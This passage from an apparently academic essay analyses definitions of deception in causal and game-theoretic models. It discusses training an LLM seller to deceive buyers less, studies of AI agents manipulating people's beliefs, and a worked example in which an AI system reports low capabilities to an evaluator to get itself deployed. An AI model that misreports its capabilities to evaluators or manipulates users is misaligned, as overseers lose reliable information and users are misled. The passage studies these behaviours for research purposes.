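Abdulhai and colleagues also used the measure to train a seller. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, to lower its belief misalignment through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. They also tried ordinary training on a filtered set of conversations. Task reward measures how well the seller did at its task.

| Seller | Belief misalignment | Task reward |
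|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Trained on filtered conversations | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 0.11 | 0.40 |

Reinforcement learning reduced the score by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned version, but the seller lost about a quarter of its task reward. Training on filtered conversations roughly halved the score with almost no loss of task reward. Asking models to be honest was unreliable. A larger Llama model told to be truthful scored 0.75, higher than any seller in the table.

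The 77.6% figure is easy to misread because the researchers rescaled the house task scores, which generally ran from −1 to 0.5, to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling was linear over that range, a conversation that left the buyer's errors unchanged would score about 0.67. The instruction-tuned model's 0.49 would then mean that buyers on average ended up better informed than they began, and the trained model's 0.11 would mean that they learned even more. The training probably made the seller more informative, but the 0.49 does not mean that the original seller deceived buyers roughly half the time.

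### Real listeners

The accuracy of a belief variable depends on the listener we assume. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can overstate deception if the listener reads too much into minor cues, and understate it if the listener is a sceptic. They reply that this problem does not arise because their own listener is rational. That may be true of a simulated listener, but people can update their beliefs quite differently.

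*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The study recorded the opinions of 391 people in the UK on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after they read comments from Reddit. Six language models then simulated each participant. The simulated opinions changed more often than the participants' did, but by smaller amounts, and the models could not predict which comments people would find convincing. When given each person's real starting opinion, five of the six models showed no systematic bias in one direction, though they still made sizeable errors about individuals. Without those starting opinions, all six failed. This matters for belief misalignment because its baseline is the listener's prior, which was also a guess in the dialogue experiments.

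Language models also respond to different features of an argument than people do. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, found only slight agreement between the two about which arguments change minds. Cohen's kappa was between 0.079 and 0.178, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. New content and assertive language had more effect on people, while formatting and how closely an argument matched the topic had more effect on the models.

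Even the same person may update differently after a warning. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked to an AI agent that was trying to change their views. Their beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the agent's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points among participants who saw notices during the conversation pointing out the manipulation. The standard deviations were above 20 points in both groups, so no single updating rule would have described everyone well.

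The best reply to this objection is that the assumption is explicit, so anyone can change or test it. In the naive listener model, a modeller can raise ε to represent a listener made more suspicious by a warning, then recalculate the results. Researchers can also compare a model's predictions with real people's responses. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask an AI system for everyday advice on matters such as investing or loneliness. In some conversations, the system had a hidden aim. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Language models' predictions of the changes in these ratings had correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual changes, and some models consistently overestimated or underestimated how much the ratings would change.

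They also tried four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, and none of the results correlated with how much people's beliefs changed. Examining the messages alone is therefore a poor way to find out how they affected the listener. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) records belief change and behaviour separately. The researchers check whether participants who start out neutral or leaning towards the view the AI is promoting come to believe it more strongly, and whether those who start out opposed switch sides. They compare both groups with people who had no contact with the AI.

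The decision-based definition also depends on assumptions about the target, and a modeller who gets T's payoffs wrong can attribute the wrong belief to T. An explicit belief variable requires more assumptions, but we can check them by measuring how messages change beliefs and how beliefs change decisions.

### Deceivers who think further ahead

The listener's model of the speaker can fail in a subtler way than naivety. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that differ in how deeply they model one another. T updates its beliefs correctly, but only over the types of opponent it can imagine. It has a false belief if it gives some wrong type at least as much probability as S's real type. Because a tie is enough, T can count as deceived when it is merely unsure.

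In their main example, S receives one unit of money in each of 12 rounds and offers T a share. If T refuses, neither gets anything. T thinks S either makes random offers or is a simple bargainer, who starts low and raises its offer when T refuses. Refusing a bargainer can earn T more, but refusing a random sender is pointless because its next offer will not depend on what T does.

A more sophisticated S can predict this reasoning. It opens with a generous offer, which a simple bargainer would be very unlikely to make, so T concludes that the offers are random. S then cuts its offers sharply. T sees nothing wrong, because a random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers, and it continues to accept. S keeps between 40% and 70% more than T expects.

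T updates its beliefs correctly given its assumptions, but the possibilities it considers don't include the real S, and no amount of evidence can correct that by Bayes's rule. Alon and colleagues therefore give T a separate alarm that goes off when S's behaviour differs too much from what T expected. T then stops acting on its beliefs about S and switches to a defensive policy, which makes exploiting it less profitable.

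### When players believe in different games

In an ordinary causal game, T can be wrong about the value of a variable, as when a weak S bluffs, but no player can be wrong about the arrows, the payoffs or what the others believe. Foxabbott and colleagues remove this restriction with incomplete-information influence diagrams. The framework has a set of possible games and marks one as real. Each game includes the probabilities that every player would give to the games in the set if that game were real. A belief about which game is real is therefore also a belief about what the other players believe, what they believe about one another, and so on indefinitely.

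In the example, a human evaluates an AI system whose capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The system reports that its capabilities are high or low, and the human then decides whether to deploy it. The system gets a payoff of 1 if it is deployed and −1 if not, while the human gets 0 for not deploying it. The human is testing for honesty, but the system believes the test is for dangerous capabilities.

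| | Real game | Game the AI system believes in |
|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | Capabilities and report | Report only |
| Human's payoff for deploying | 1 if the report is honest, −5 if not | 1 if capabilities are low, −5 if high |

In the game the system believes in, it should always report low capabilities. The human would then learn nothing from the report and expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from deploying the system, which is better than 0, so the system expects to be deployed every time. In the real game, the human can see when the report is false and refuses to deploy the system whenever its capabilities are high. The system averages 0.8 by always reporting low, and would have averaged 1 by being honest.

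The attempt to deceive the human fails because the human always knows the system's capabilities. The system makes the attempt because it has false beliefs about what the human can see and what the human wants. It also wrongly thinks the human shares its view of the game. An ordinary causal game cannot include any of these errors.

Game theorists usually handle uncertainty about which game is being played by adding a chance event at the start that selects the game. The players share the same prior probabilities for this event and then receive different information. This doesn't work here because the system is certain that the real game is not being played, and it would have the same belief if the other game were real. The shared prior would therefore have to give the real game a probability of zero, but then the human could not be certain that it is being played. Giving the real game a tiny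 probability instead would come close, but the system would then be only nearly certain.

Nash equilibrium also becomes less useful. The human knows that the system's imagined game isn't real, so any plan for playing it is a best response, including acting at random. The system thinks that the game is real and that the human is rational, so it has no reason to expect random behaviour. Foxabbott and colleagues instead limit how many levels of belief the players have and work upwards from the lowest. Suppose that the system thinks the human expects an honest report. It predicts that the human will deploy it if it reports low capabilities, so it always reports low capabilities. The real human predicts this, checks the report against the system's true capabilities, and deploys the system only if they match.

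The same framework could represent the naive house buyer by giving her a game in which the seller nearly always tells the truth. It is less suited to showing how a message changes her mind, because beliefs are attached to the players from the start. Players can take account of what they see, but no node in the graph represents the resulting belief.

### Belief as a causal role

A third approach keeps a node for belief but does not require anyone to observe or report it. It comes from functionalism, the view that a state is a belief because of what causes it and what it causes. The philosopher David Lewis was one of its main defenders. In "Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications" (1972), he compared a psychological theory to a detective's account of a murder by three unknown people, X, Y and Z. The account defines X, Y and Z by what each of them did, so the culprits are whoever fits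 that description, even if nobody knows their names yet.

In the same way, T's belief that S is strong would be whatever state of T tends to arise when T sees signs of strength and tends to make T hold back, given what T wants. The state might be a pattern of activity in a brain or a neural network. Like the decision-based definition, this one relies on how T would behave, but it also assumes that T has a state with these causes and effects. Whether a state defined this way can also cause the behaviour is a further question.

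Cognitive scientists infer such hidden states with a method called Bayesian theory of mind. They start with a model of how someone with given beliefs and goals would plan and act, then work backward from what the person did to the beliefs that best explain it. *AutoToM* (2025), which automates the method, calls this backward step Bayesian inverse planning.

We can try it on Usman, with constructed numbers. Suppose that he was either confident, giving a 90% chance that Robb was in, or doubtful, giving 20%, and that we initially consider these equally likely. Getting the keyboard is worth 4 to him, waiting costs 1, and leaving is worth 0. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 to a confident Usman and 0.2 × 4 − 1 = −0.2 to a doubtful one. People don't always choose the better option, so we use a standard formula that makes better options more likely:

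P(wait) = 1 / (1 + e^(−value of waiting))

A confident Usman waits with probability 0.93 and a doubtful one with probability 0.45. Since he did wait, the probability that he was confident is:

(0.5 × 0.93) / (0.5 × 0.93 + 0.5 × 0.45) ≈ 0.67

Under the decision-based definition, if Usman would have left on seeing that Robb was out, then he simply believed that Robb was in. Inverse planning makes this belief likely but leaves a one in three chance that he was doubtful. It also makes the answer depend on what he wanted. If the keyboard was worth 10 to him, even a doubtful Usman would probably have waited, so the probability that he was confident falls to 0.58.

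Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, used a model of this kind to study which beliefs people attribute to others. They showed 41 participants animations of a player looking for a treasure chest behind locked doors, with some of the keys hidden in boxes. Participants then ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to use each one. In the model, the player believes something if their credence in it is above a threshold.

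The researchers compared several explanations of the rankings. One was accuracy, the probability that the statement was true given what the player had done. Another was informativity, or how much someone would learn from the statement if they could see the boxes but had drawn no conclusions from the player's movements. The third was causal relevance, which they calculated by intervening on the belief in the model and checking whether the player would still have acted the same way. If a player walks to box 1, "thinks there is a blue key in box 1" scores well because the player would probably not have gone there without that belief. "Believes box 2 is empty" may be just as true but explains less about why the player went to box 1.

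Causal relevance had a correlation of 0.81 with the participants' rankings, compared with 0.36 for accuracy and 0.43 for informativity. Accuracy and informativity together reached 0.68, and adding both to causal relevance raised the correlation only to 0.82. Accuracy scored low partly because the researchers deliberately chose statements that were all plausible. Still, the result suggests that when people say what someone believes, they are usually trying to identify a cause of what that person did. This fits a model with an arrow from belief to decision. The calculation also requires such a model, because otherwise there would be no belief to intervene on.

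The method also depends on what it assumes about how the player plans. In one scenario, the player went to box 3. The model gave a low rank to the statement that the player believed a red key was in box 2 or box 3, because a rational player who believed this would have tried box 2 first, which was closer. Participants ranked the statement higher, apparently because they did not expect such efficient planning.

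## Can a belief defined by a decision be a causal variable?

We often explain what people do by what they believe. If T held back because it believed that S was strong, then the belief was a cause of the decision, and a causal model can represent this only if it has a variable for the belief. Explicit belief variables serve this purpose, but the decision-based definition seems to offer a simpler one, because it determines in every run of the war game whether T believes that S is strong. Let B be 1 if T believes this under the definition and 0 if it does not. Before adding B to the graph, we need to know what a variable in a causal model may stand for.

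### Criteria for choosing variables

A causal model describes the world only once someone specifies what its variables and equations stand for. Halpern and Hitchcock regard the choice of variables as partly subjective. Once a modeller has chosen them, however, the world determines which equations are correct, and a bad choice leads to wrong or misleading predictions about interventions. Philosophers call a model and its interpretation apt if they are fit for deciding what caused what in a given situation.

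Jenn McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, reports universal agreement on three requirements for variables in a causal model. A variable's values, such as "open" and "closed" for a door, must be exclusive, so that it never has two at once, and exhaustive, so that it always has one. Different variables must also stand for distinct things, with no logical or definitional link between them.

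Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate the need for distinct variables with the example of Martha, who says "hello" loudly. If she had not said "hello", she could not have said it loudly, but saying it did not cause her to say it loudly. If a model had separate variables for saying "hello" and saying it loudly, we could intervene to make Martha say "hello" loudly without saying "hello", which is impossible. Requiring variables to be distinct rules out such interventions and keeps us from mistaking a link between meanings for a causal one.

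Philosophers have proposed several other criteria, and the second part of McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* explains why none is generally accepted. James Woodward, among others, defends independent manipulability, while Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer support the conditions on serious possibilities and intrinsic values.

| Disputed criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Independent manipulability | Every combination of values of the different variables is possible |
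| Serious possibilities | The model includes only possibilities worth taking seriously |
| Intrinsic values | Each value stands for how a thing is in itself, not for how it relates to other things |
| Proportionality | A cause is enough for its effect and includes no unnecessary detail |
| Stability | Adding or removing variables does not reverse the verdict on what caused what |

B's values are exclusive because the definition never gives B both values at once. They are also exhaustive, as long as 0 covers every way of not believing that S is strong. A target then gets 0 if it believes that S is weak, if it sends a scout because it has no opinion, or if it is unresponsive, meaning that it would do the same thing whichever type it saw. If the two values were "believes S is strong" and "believes S is weak", B would have no value for the last two targets.

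B presupposes that T gets to decide. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a variable with a similar presupposition. It represents whether Jones dies just before his 80th birthday or lives on, and it has no value if Jones was never born. Suppose that a messenger convinces T that S is strong, and a truce then ends the war before T has to choose. T has made no decision to compare with anything, so B has no value, even though T has plainly formed an opinion.

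### Is B distinct from the decision?

The rule for what a target would do on each thing it might observe is its response function. In the war game, T would hold back if it saw that S was strong and attack if it saw that S was weak. If we treat this as fixed, the definition reduces to:

B = 1 if and only if T holds back

B is then another name for the decision. T cannot attack while B is 1, just as Martha cannot say "hello" loudly without saying it. B fails the test of distinctness, so an arrow from B to the decision would represent a definition as a cause.

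The same problem appears when we intervene on the decision. If T's belief causes its decision, forcing the decision should not change the belief, just as forcing up a barometer's reading does not change the air pressure. Suppose T's scouts report that S is weak and T prepares to attack, but T's king forbids it at the last minute, so T holds back. If we leave T's response function as it was, B is now 1, so T supposedly believes that S is strong. If we instead assume that the king's order would also have stopped T in the comparison cases, T is unresponsive and B is 0, but B would also be 0 if T were convinced that S was strong. Either way, the order determines the value of B regardless of what T thinks.

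### Letting the response function vary

A defender can reply that T might have had a different response function. Four response functions are possible with two actions, and the table gives the value of B for each.

| What T would do on seeing S's type | B if T holds back | B if T attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back if strong, attack if weak | 1 | 0 |
| Attack if strong, hold back if weak | 0 | 1 |
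| Hold back either way | 0 | 0 |
| Attack either way | 0 | 0 |

Now all four combinations of B and the decision can occur. For example, a T that wants a worthy opponent would attack only a strong S, so it can attack while B is 1.

Work on what distinctness means supports this reply. McDonald's survey describes a single train that can reach a station by either of two tracks. With only one train, the two tracks cannot both be occupied, so the left track being occupied and the right track being occupied cannot be separate variables. They can be separate if there could have been a second train. Allowing a second train also affects what counts as a cause, because the model then implies that throwing the switch caused the train to arrive, although it would have arrived by either track.

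In *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, McDonald describes two lamps on one switch, one on when the switch is up and the other on when it is down. There is only enough copper wire to complete one circuit at a time, so the lamps cannot both be on, but they could be if we allowed for the possibility of more wire. McDonald concludes that a model is accurate only relative to a "modal profile", which specifies what we hold fixed about a situation and what we allow to vary. On this view, B and the decision are distinct if we let T's response function vary, but not if we hold it fixed.

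The lamps differ from B because, with enough wire, we can turn off one lamp and leave the other on. According to the table, we can change B from 1 to 0 while T still holds back only by giving T a different response function. We could do this by giving T a payoff of 2 for leaving S alone, which is more than the 1 it would get by attacking a weak S. T would then hold back whatever it saw, so B would be 0. But we would only have changed what T wants, and T would still be 90% sure that S is strong.

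B can also stay the same when T's opinion changes a good deal. If T's credence that S is strong falls from 0.9 to 0.6, T still does better by holding back, so B stays at 1. B is therefore a poor candidate for T's state of mind, since it can change when only T's payoffs have changed and stay fixed through a large shift in T's opinion.

Many theories of causation count one thing as a cause of another if at least one apt model says so. A defender of B would then need only one suitable modal profile. McDonald shows why this is too easy with the example of a prince who eats biscuits when he should be watering the Queen's plant. The greenhouse is open only from 12:00 to 12:15, and the biscuits are available only during the same fifteen minutes, in a tearoom at least twenty minutes away. If we hold the lock and the palace layout fixed, the prince either eats biscuits or waters the plant, and the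 model implies that eating biscuits caused the plant to wilt. McDonald therefore makes causal claims relative to a modal profile and requires us to state which one we are using. A defender of B would then have to admit that the claim depends on letting T's preferences vary.

### Putting B in the model anyway

If T's response function can vary, it also belongs in the model as a variable, R, since it affects what T does. The table then gives B a value for every combination of R and the decision, so we can't set all three independently, which violates independent manipulability. B looked distinct from the decision only because we let R vary without including it in the model.

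*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) includes variables like these by extending causal models with constraints that hold by logic or definition. One example has variables for the temperature in Celsius, the same temperature in Fahrenheit, and heatstroke, which occurs at 40°C or above. The temperature is 35°C, or 95°F. If we set the Fahrenheit variable to 104 and do nothing else, the model has no solution, because the Celsius variable is still 35. We also have to disconnect the Celsius variable from its causal equation, so that the constraint can set it to 40 and the model correctly predicts heatstroke.

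We could add B to the war game on the same terms. With T's response function fixed, B would be a second scale for T's decision, as Fahrenheit is for a temperature given in Celsius. To set B to 0, we would have to disconnect the decision from its usual causes, and the constraint linking B to the decision would then make T attack. B could have any effect the decision has, such as saving a weak S from attack, but it could not cause the decision.

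With R free to vary, B is more like total cholesterol, another example from Beckers and colleagues. Total cholesterol is the sum of several kinds, including LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is beneficial, so the effect of changing the total depends on which kind is changed. Interventions on B are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose that a weak S defends and T holds back, which gives S a payoff of 2. If we set B to 0 by making T attack, S gets 0. If we set it to 0 by paying T to leave S alone, S still gets 2. The model therefore does not determine what would have happened to S if T had not believed that S was strong, which is the question we would want a belief variable to answer.

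### The disputed criteria

The requirement to include only serious possibilities makes it harder to keep B distinct from the decision. A general who wants to win the war would not attack strong opponents and spare weak ones. If we exclude generals who would, along with those who would do the same thing whatever they saw, T has only its original response function left, and B is once again just the decision. McDonald notes that nobody has settled what makes a possibility serious. If the answer depends on human interests, then so do the resulting claims about causes.

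B also fails the condition on intrinsic values. That condition is meant to exclude properties like "being such that Socrates died in Athens", which everyone alive today has. Without a rule like this, a stranger's having this property could count as a cause of Plato's grief. In a constructed example for B, a customer has heard that a used car has never been in an accident but has not yet seen the price. At £5,000, she would buy the car if she saw that the claim was true and leave if she saw that it was false. She buys it, so the definition implies that she believed the claim. At £20,000, she would leave in either case, so the definition could not attribute the belief to her. By this definition, the dealer could have changed whether she believed him by swapping the price tag while she was still outside, even though nothing about her would have been different at the time.

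The condition may be too strict, so this failure is not decisive. In another of McDonald's examples, Socrates' wife Xanthippe does not love him but values being married, and becoming a widow makes her sad. Being a widow depends on what happened to someone else, yet it seems to be a cause of her sadness. A weaker rule would exclude only properties that have nothing to do with the thing itself. B might satisfy that rule, since it depends partly on the customer's own dispositions.

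Proportionality gives us no reason to prefer B to a variable for what T thinks. T holds back whenever its credence that S is strong is above 0.5, so an exact figure like 0.9 contains more detail than we need to explain the decision. B has no extra detail, but only because we calculated it from the decision. A variable that is 1 whenever T's credence is above 0.5 would be just as simple. It would be distinct from the decision, because T could be 90% sure that S is strong and still attack, either by mistake or because an ally had paid it to. We can also vary T's credence without changing its payoffs.

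### A second decision

To test stability, suppose that T must also decide whether to keep its siege engines. Keeping them costs 1. If S turns out to be weak and T no longer has them, T loses 20 by missing its chance to take the town later. T would get rid of them if it saw that S was strong and keep them if it saw that S was weak. With a credence of 0.9 that S is strong, it expects to lose:

0.1 × 20 = 2

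by getting rid of them, so it pays 1 to keep them. T acts as if S is strong when it holds back and as if S is weak when it keeps the siege engines. This resembles the charity treasurer's budget and bet, but here T makes both decisions at once.

If we apply the definition to each decision separately, T believes both that S is strong and that S is weak. If we treat the two as a single combined decision, T believes neither, because it would hold back and get rid of the engines if it saw that S was strong, and attack and keep them if it saw that S was weak, but it actually holds back and keeps them. So adding the second decision to the model changes B from 1 to 0, and a weak S's bluff no longer counts as deception, even though neither agent has changed its mind.

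Halpern and Hitchcock suggest a test for such cases. If the verdict keeps changing as we add variables, a lawyer could fairly object to any particular model in the series. If it settles down, that is a strong reason to accept the model at which it does. The verdict on combined decisions does eventually settle, but not in a useful way. Suppose that T has credence p that S is strong and can pay 1 to avoid losing L if S is weak. It pays whenever:

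(1 − p) × L > 1

At a credence of 0.9, T hedges once the possible loss is more than 10. At 0.99, it hedges once the loss is more than 100. At any credence below 1, a large enough loss will make T hedge, and adding more decisions after that cannot restore the match. As we add higher-stakes decisions, T still counts as believing that S is strong only if it is completely certain. This fits Starace and colleagues' description of acceptance as acting as though one is certain, but people believe many things without being certain of them.

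Few philosophers treat stability as a requirement in its own right. On some theories, the verdict depends on all apt models together, so a disagreement between two of them need not reverse it. That doesn't help much here, because the two models assign different values to B itself, and we would have to decide which value represents T's belief. A credence variable avoids the problem, since its value stays at 0.9 however many decisions we add.

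### Claims about what will happen

The definition relies on a counterfactual in which T observes φ, which adds a link from φ to T's decision. Ward and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that this link cannot start from anything that T's decision influences, because that would create a cycle in the graph. This excludes many of the things people lie about. For example, a quack might tell a patient that a useless pill will cure her if she takes it. Her recovery may depend on whether she takes the pill, so she can't observe the outcome before deciding.

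We can write out what goes wrong. Sahbane and colleagues allow φ to be any logical combination of statements about the variables, so let φ be "she does not take the pill or she recovers". Let P be 1 if she takes the pill and 0 if not, and let K be 1 if φ is true and 0 if not. Suppose that she would take the pill if and only if she saw that φ was true. The pill doesn't work and she would not recover without it, so φ is true only if she doesn't take it:

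P = K

K = 1 − P

No values satisfy both equations. If she takes the pill, φ is false, so she would not have taken it. If she doesn't take it, φ is true, so she would have taken it.

Halpern and Hitchcock discuss the same pair of equations in a story about a careless camper. He goes camping in June unless there is a forest fire, and if he goes, he starts one. With a single variable for fire, the equations have no solution. Halpern and Hitchcock instead use one variable for fire in May and another for fire in June, so that a fire in May affects his plans, and his plans affect whether there is one in June.

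Separating the times doesn't work in the patient example, because her recovery can only come after her decision. But we can replace the claim about her recovery with a claim about the pill. Let E be 1 if the pill would work for her and 0 if not. Her recovery depends on E and on whether she takes the pill, but E doesn't depend on her decision, so we can safely add a link from E to her decision. She would take the pill if she saw that it worked and refuse it if she saw that it didn't. If she takes it without seeing whether it works, she believes that it does. The new claim is also closer to what the quack meant, because the original φ would be true even with a useless pill if she refused to take it.

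Some claims are harder to restate. Suppose S tells T that a neighbouring duke will join T's attack if T launches one. The earlier fact is the duke's policy, and we could let T see it. But if the duke knew that T could see his policy, he might choose a different one, so the modeller has to decide whether to hold it fixed. Claims about chance events, such as a surgeon's promise that a risky operation will succeed, raise another difficulty. A structural causal game draws all the random facts at the start, so it always contains an earlier fact that determines the result. In reality, there may be no such fact until the operation happens.

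The problem is harder still if S makes a claim about T's own decision, such as "You will surrender by nightfall." The only earlier facts that could make this claim true or false are how T is disposed to act and what it will see. We would have to show T its own future decision and ask how it would respond.

Another option is to allow cycles. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) defines a solution as a fixed point, a set of values that satisfies all the equations at once, and the modeller supplies a rule for selecting an equilibrium. This might help with self-fulfilling claims. Suppose a bank will fail if and only if its largest depositor withdraws his money, and he would withdraw it if and only if he saw the bank was going to fail. There are two fixed points, one in which he withdraws and the bank fails, and one in which neither happens. The modeller's rule can pick out one of them, although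 the answer then depends partly on that rule. Such a rule cannot help with the patient and the useless pill, because her equations have no fixed point.

### Facts that nobody could observe

The counterfactual observation does not require anyone in the game to know the fact. Ward and colleagues describe an AI system that can deliver a secret intelligence report to a human commander or withhold it. The report predicts whether another country is about to launch a nuclear attack, and the AI system has not read it. The commander wants to retaliate against an attack, while the AI system's goal is to prevent any launch. If an attack is unlikely, the commander will not launch without the report, so the AI system withholds it. When the report predicts an attack, the commander would have launched after seeing it. Under the 2022 definition, the AI system therefore has an incentive to deceive the commander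 about something that neither of them knows.

The commander could at least have read the report. Suppose instead that a medium tells a widow that her late husband forgives her, and the widow pays for another session. Under the definition, she believes the medium if she would also have paid after observing that her husband forgives her, but not after observing that he doesn't. We can draw the extra link in the graph, but it is hard to say what she would be observing. If she heard her husband's own voice, she would learn much more than whether he forgives her, and might decide that she no longer needs a medium. If she found out in some other way, she might respond differently. Under the definition, we can attribute a belief to her only if we specify how she would find out, but she can believe that her husband forgives her whether or not anyone has specified that.

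### The logical connection argument

Philosophers argued about a similar problem in the 1960s, when many held that a person's reasons could not cause the person's actions. In *Free Action* (1961), A. I. Melden defended this view with what became known as the logical connection argument. Following David Hume, he held that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect. But an act of will cannot be described without mentioning the action it is directed at, so Melden concluded that willing to raise one's arm could not be a cause of raising it.

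Donald Davidson replied in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that logical connections hold between descriptions, whereas causation holds between the events described. Suppose a dropped match caused a forest fire. If we call the dropping of the match "the cause of the fire", then the sentence "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is trivial, but dropping the match still caused the fire. Similarly, a desire could cause an action even if we describe the desire in terms of the action it leads to.

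Davidson also gave a positive argument for treating reasons as causes. Someone may have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Davidson thought the difference between acting for a reason and merely having it had to be causal. B does not capture this difference. Suppose T thinks S is about as likely to be weak as strong, and holds back only because its horses are sick. If T would still have attacked on seeing that S was weak, B is 1, just as it would be if T had held back because S looked strong.

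Davidson's reply works for any belief that is a state of T in its own right, even if we describe that state by its effects. Functionalists think of a belief as such a state, perhaps a pattern of activity in T's brain. It can still be a cause if we call it "the state that makes T hold back". In principle, we could also identify it in some other way and then change it without changing T's preferences.

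The reply fails for B because we calculate B from T's decision and response function, and it does not refer to any further state of T. Similarly, we calculate a football team's points total from its results, so the total can't have caused those results, although the players' skill could have. Calling the dropped match "the cause of the fire" was harmless because the match existed and we could have described it without mentioning the fire.

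T's response function specifies what T would do if it saw that S was strong and what it would do if it saw that S was weak. This is a real disposition with some basis in T's brain, and it helps to cause the decision. But it is not T's belief, because T can have exactly the same response function whether it is convinced that S is strong or that S is weak.

Davidson held that a push and a hard push can be one event under two descriptions, while Jaegwon Kim and David Lewis counted them as different events. Halpern and Hitchcock regard this dispute as a pseudoproblem and recommend building a model that describes the effects of interventions correctly. By that standard, a brain state can be a separate variable if we can intervene on it without thereby settling what T decides, but B can't be, because it is defined by T's decision and setting one settles the other.

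### Belief as a condition on the model

Defenders of the definition can avoid these problems by keeping B out of the graph and treating "T believes that S is strong" as a condition that we check on a finished model. Game theorists likewise check whether two policies form a Nash equilibrium without adding a node for it, and nobody objects that being in equilibrium is not distinct from the policies. Similarly, Halpern and Hitchcock define actual causation by the results of interventions and do not give it its own variable.

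Sahbane and colleagues' program uses the definition this way. The three conditions for deception also fit this reading, since none of them requires T's belief to cause anything. The criteria for variables apply only to what goes in the graph, so B's failure to meet them is not a problem for the definition. This is a good answer, and it does not change how the deception check works.

Defenders can no longer say that T's belief caused its decision in the ordinary sense. With T's response function fixed, "T held back because it believed that S was strong" would mean only that T held back because it held back. Defenders can still say that T held back and would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. This is informative, but it describes how T responds to evidence, not what led it to hold back on this occasion.

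Starace and colleagues write that we can test an algorithm's belief through intervention, by changing its inputs and observing whether its behaviour changes. This test reveals the algorithm's response function, but it intervenes on the inputs rather than on the belief, so it does not show what the belief itself causes.

Defenders also cannot trace influence through a belief. Ward and colleagues (2022) conclude that when S passes their test for an incentive to signal, S influences T's decision only by influencing T's belief. Without a belief variable, this can only mean that S would have no incentive to influence T if T could see the relevant fact. They acknowledge that when S also influences T in some other way, it is unclear how to separate the two influences without modelling beliefs explicitly. If S both bluffs and offers a bribe, we might want to know how much of T's restraint was due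 to each, but no variable on the path from the bluff to the decision represents what T thinks of S's strength.

The same limit applies to S's effect on T. If T's response function is fixed, S can cause T to believe that S is strong only in the sense that S causes T to hold back.

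## Did the deceiver cause the belief or only the decision?

Deceiving someone means causing them to believe something false. The decision-based definition requires that S intentionally cause T's decision and that T have a false belief, but it doesn't require any connection between S's action and the belief. In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward and colleagues explain the false-belief requirement as meaning that T is "in fact caused to have a false belief", but the condition itself requires only that T believe φ and that φ be false.

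In the war game, this distinction makes no difference because S's defence can influence T only through what it suggests about S's strength. But people also influence one another through payment, threats, flattery and pressure, which can cause a decision without causing the belief that seems to go with it.

In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, a submarine, S, honestly sends another submarine, T, the location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message and T gets the location wrong. They say that this is not deception because S did not intend T's false belief. That is a good reason, but it isn't in their conditions, which mention only T's decision. The conditions exclude the case because S wanted T to avoid the mines and T did something else. They could not exclude it on that ground if S got exactly the decision it wanted.

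### Paying for peace

In a constructed variation on the war game, S can pay T tribute, which T loses if it attacks. S is weak, but a third party has convinced T that S is strong with probability 0.9. S would pay whether it was weak or strong, so T learns nothing about S's strength from the tribute.

| | S is strong | S is weak | What T expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| T attacks | 1 | 3 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 |
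| T spares S, which has paid | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| T spares S, which has not paid | 0 | 0 | 0 |

T spares S because 2 is more than 1.2. If S had not paid, T would have attacked.

Now let φ be the proposition that S is strong. If T could see S's type after S had paid, T would spare a strong S and attack a weak one. T spares S, so under the definition T believes φ, although φ is false. S does not believe φ, because it pays whatever its type.

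To check S's intention, suppose peace is worth 2 to S and the tribute costs 1. A weak S gets 1 by paying. If S's policy were instead to pay only when strong, a weak S would get 0, because T would attack it. A weak S would get 2 by keeping its money if T were certain to spare it anyway. S therefore paid in order to make T spare it.

All three conditions hold, so under the definition S deceives T about S's strength. But S only paid, and T would have had the same opinion of S's strength without the payment. Now suppose the third party lied about S merely to seem well informed and didn't care what T did. Because the third party did not intend to cause T's decision, the definition wrongly implies that S deceived T and the third party did not.

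S could also meet the conditions for deception by telling the truth. Suppose that there is no tribute, and S correctly tells T that a flood has damaged the road, which makes attacking worth 2 less. T now expects 1.2 − 2 = −0.8 from attacking, so it spares S. T would also have spared S if it had seen that S was strong, but would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. If S would have reported the flood whether it was strong or weak, all the conditions hold, and S counts as having deceived T about its strength by telling T about the road.

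This would also affect training. Under Sahbane and colleagues' shielding method, if S started by paying only when strong, it could not switch to always paying, because their check would label the new policy deceptive. Under their other method, path-specific objectives, S would never pay, because it would gain nothing by influencing T.

### Paying and lying

A second version has no third party, and T starts with a credence of only 0.3 that S is strong. A weak S pays the tribute and also claims to be strong, as a strong S would. T trusts the claim, and T's credence rises to 0.9.

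Here S needs both the tribute and the lie. If it had only paid, T would have expected more from attacking than the 2 it gets for sparing S:

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4

If S had only lied, T would have expected 1.2 from attacking and 0 from sparing it. The table compares the verdicts on the two versions.

| | S only pays | S pays and lies |
|---|---|---|
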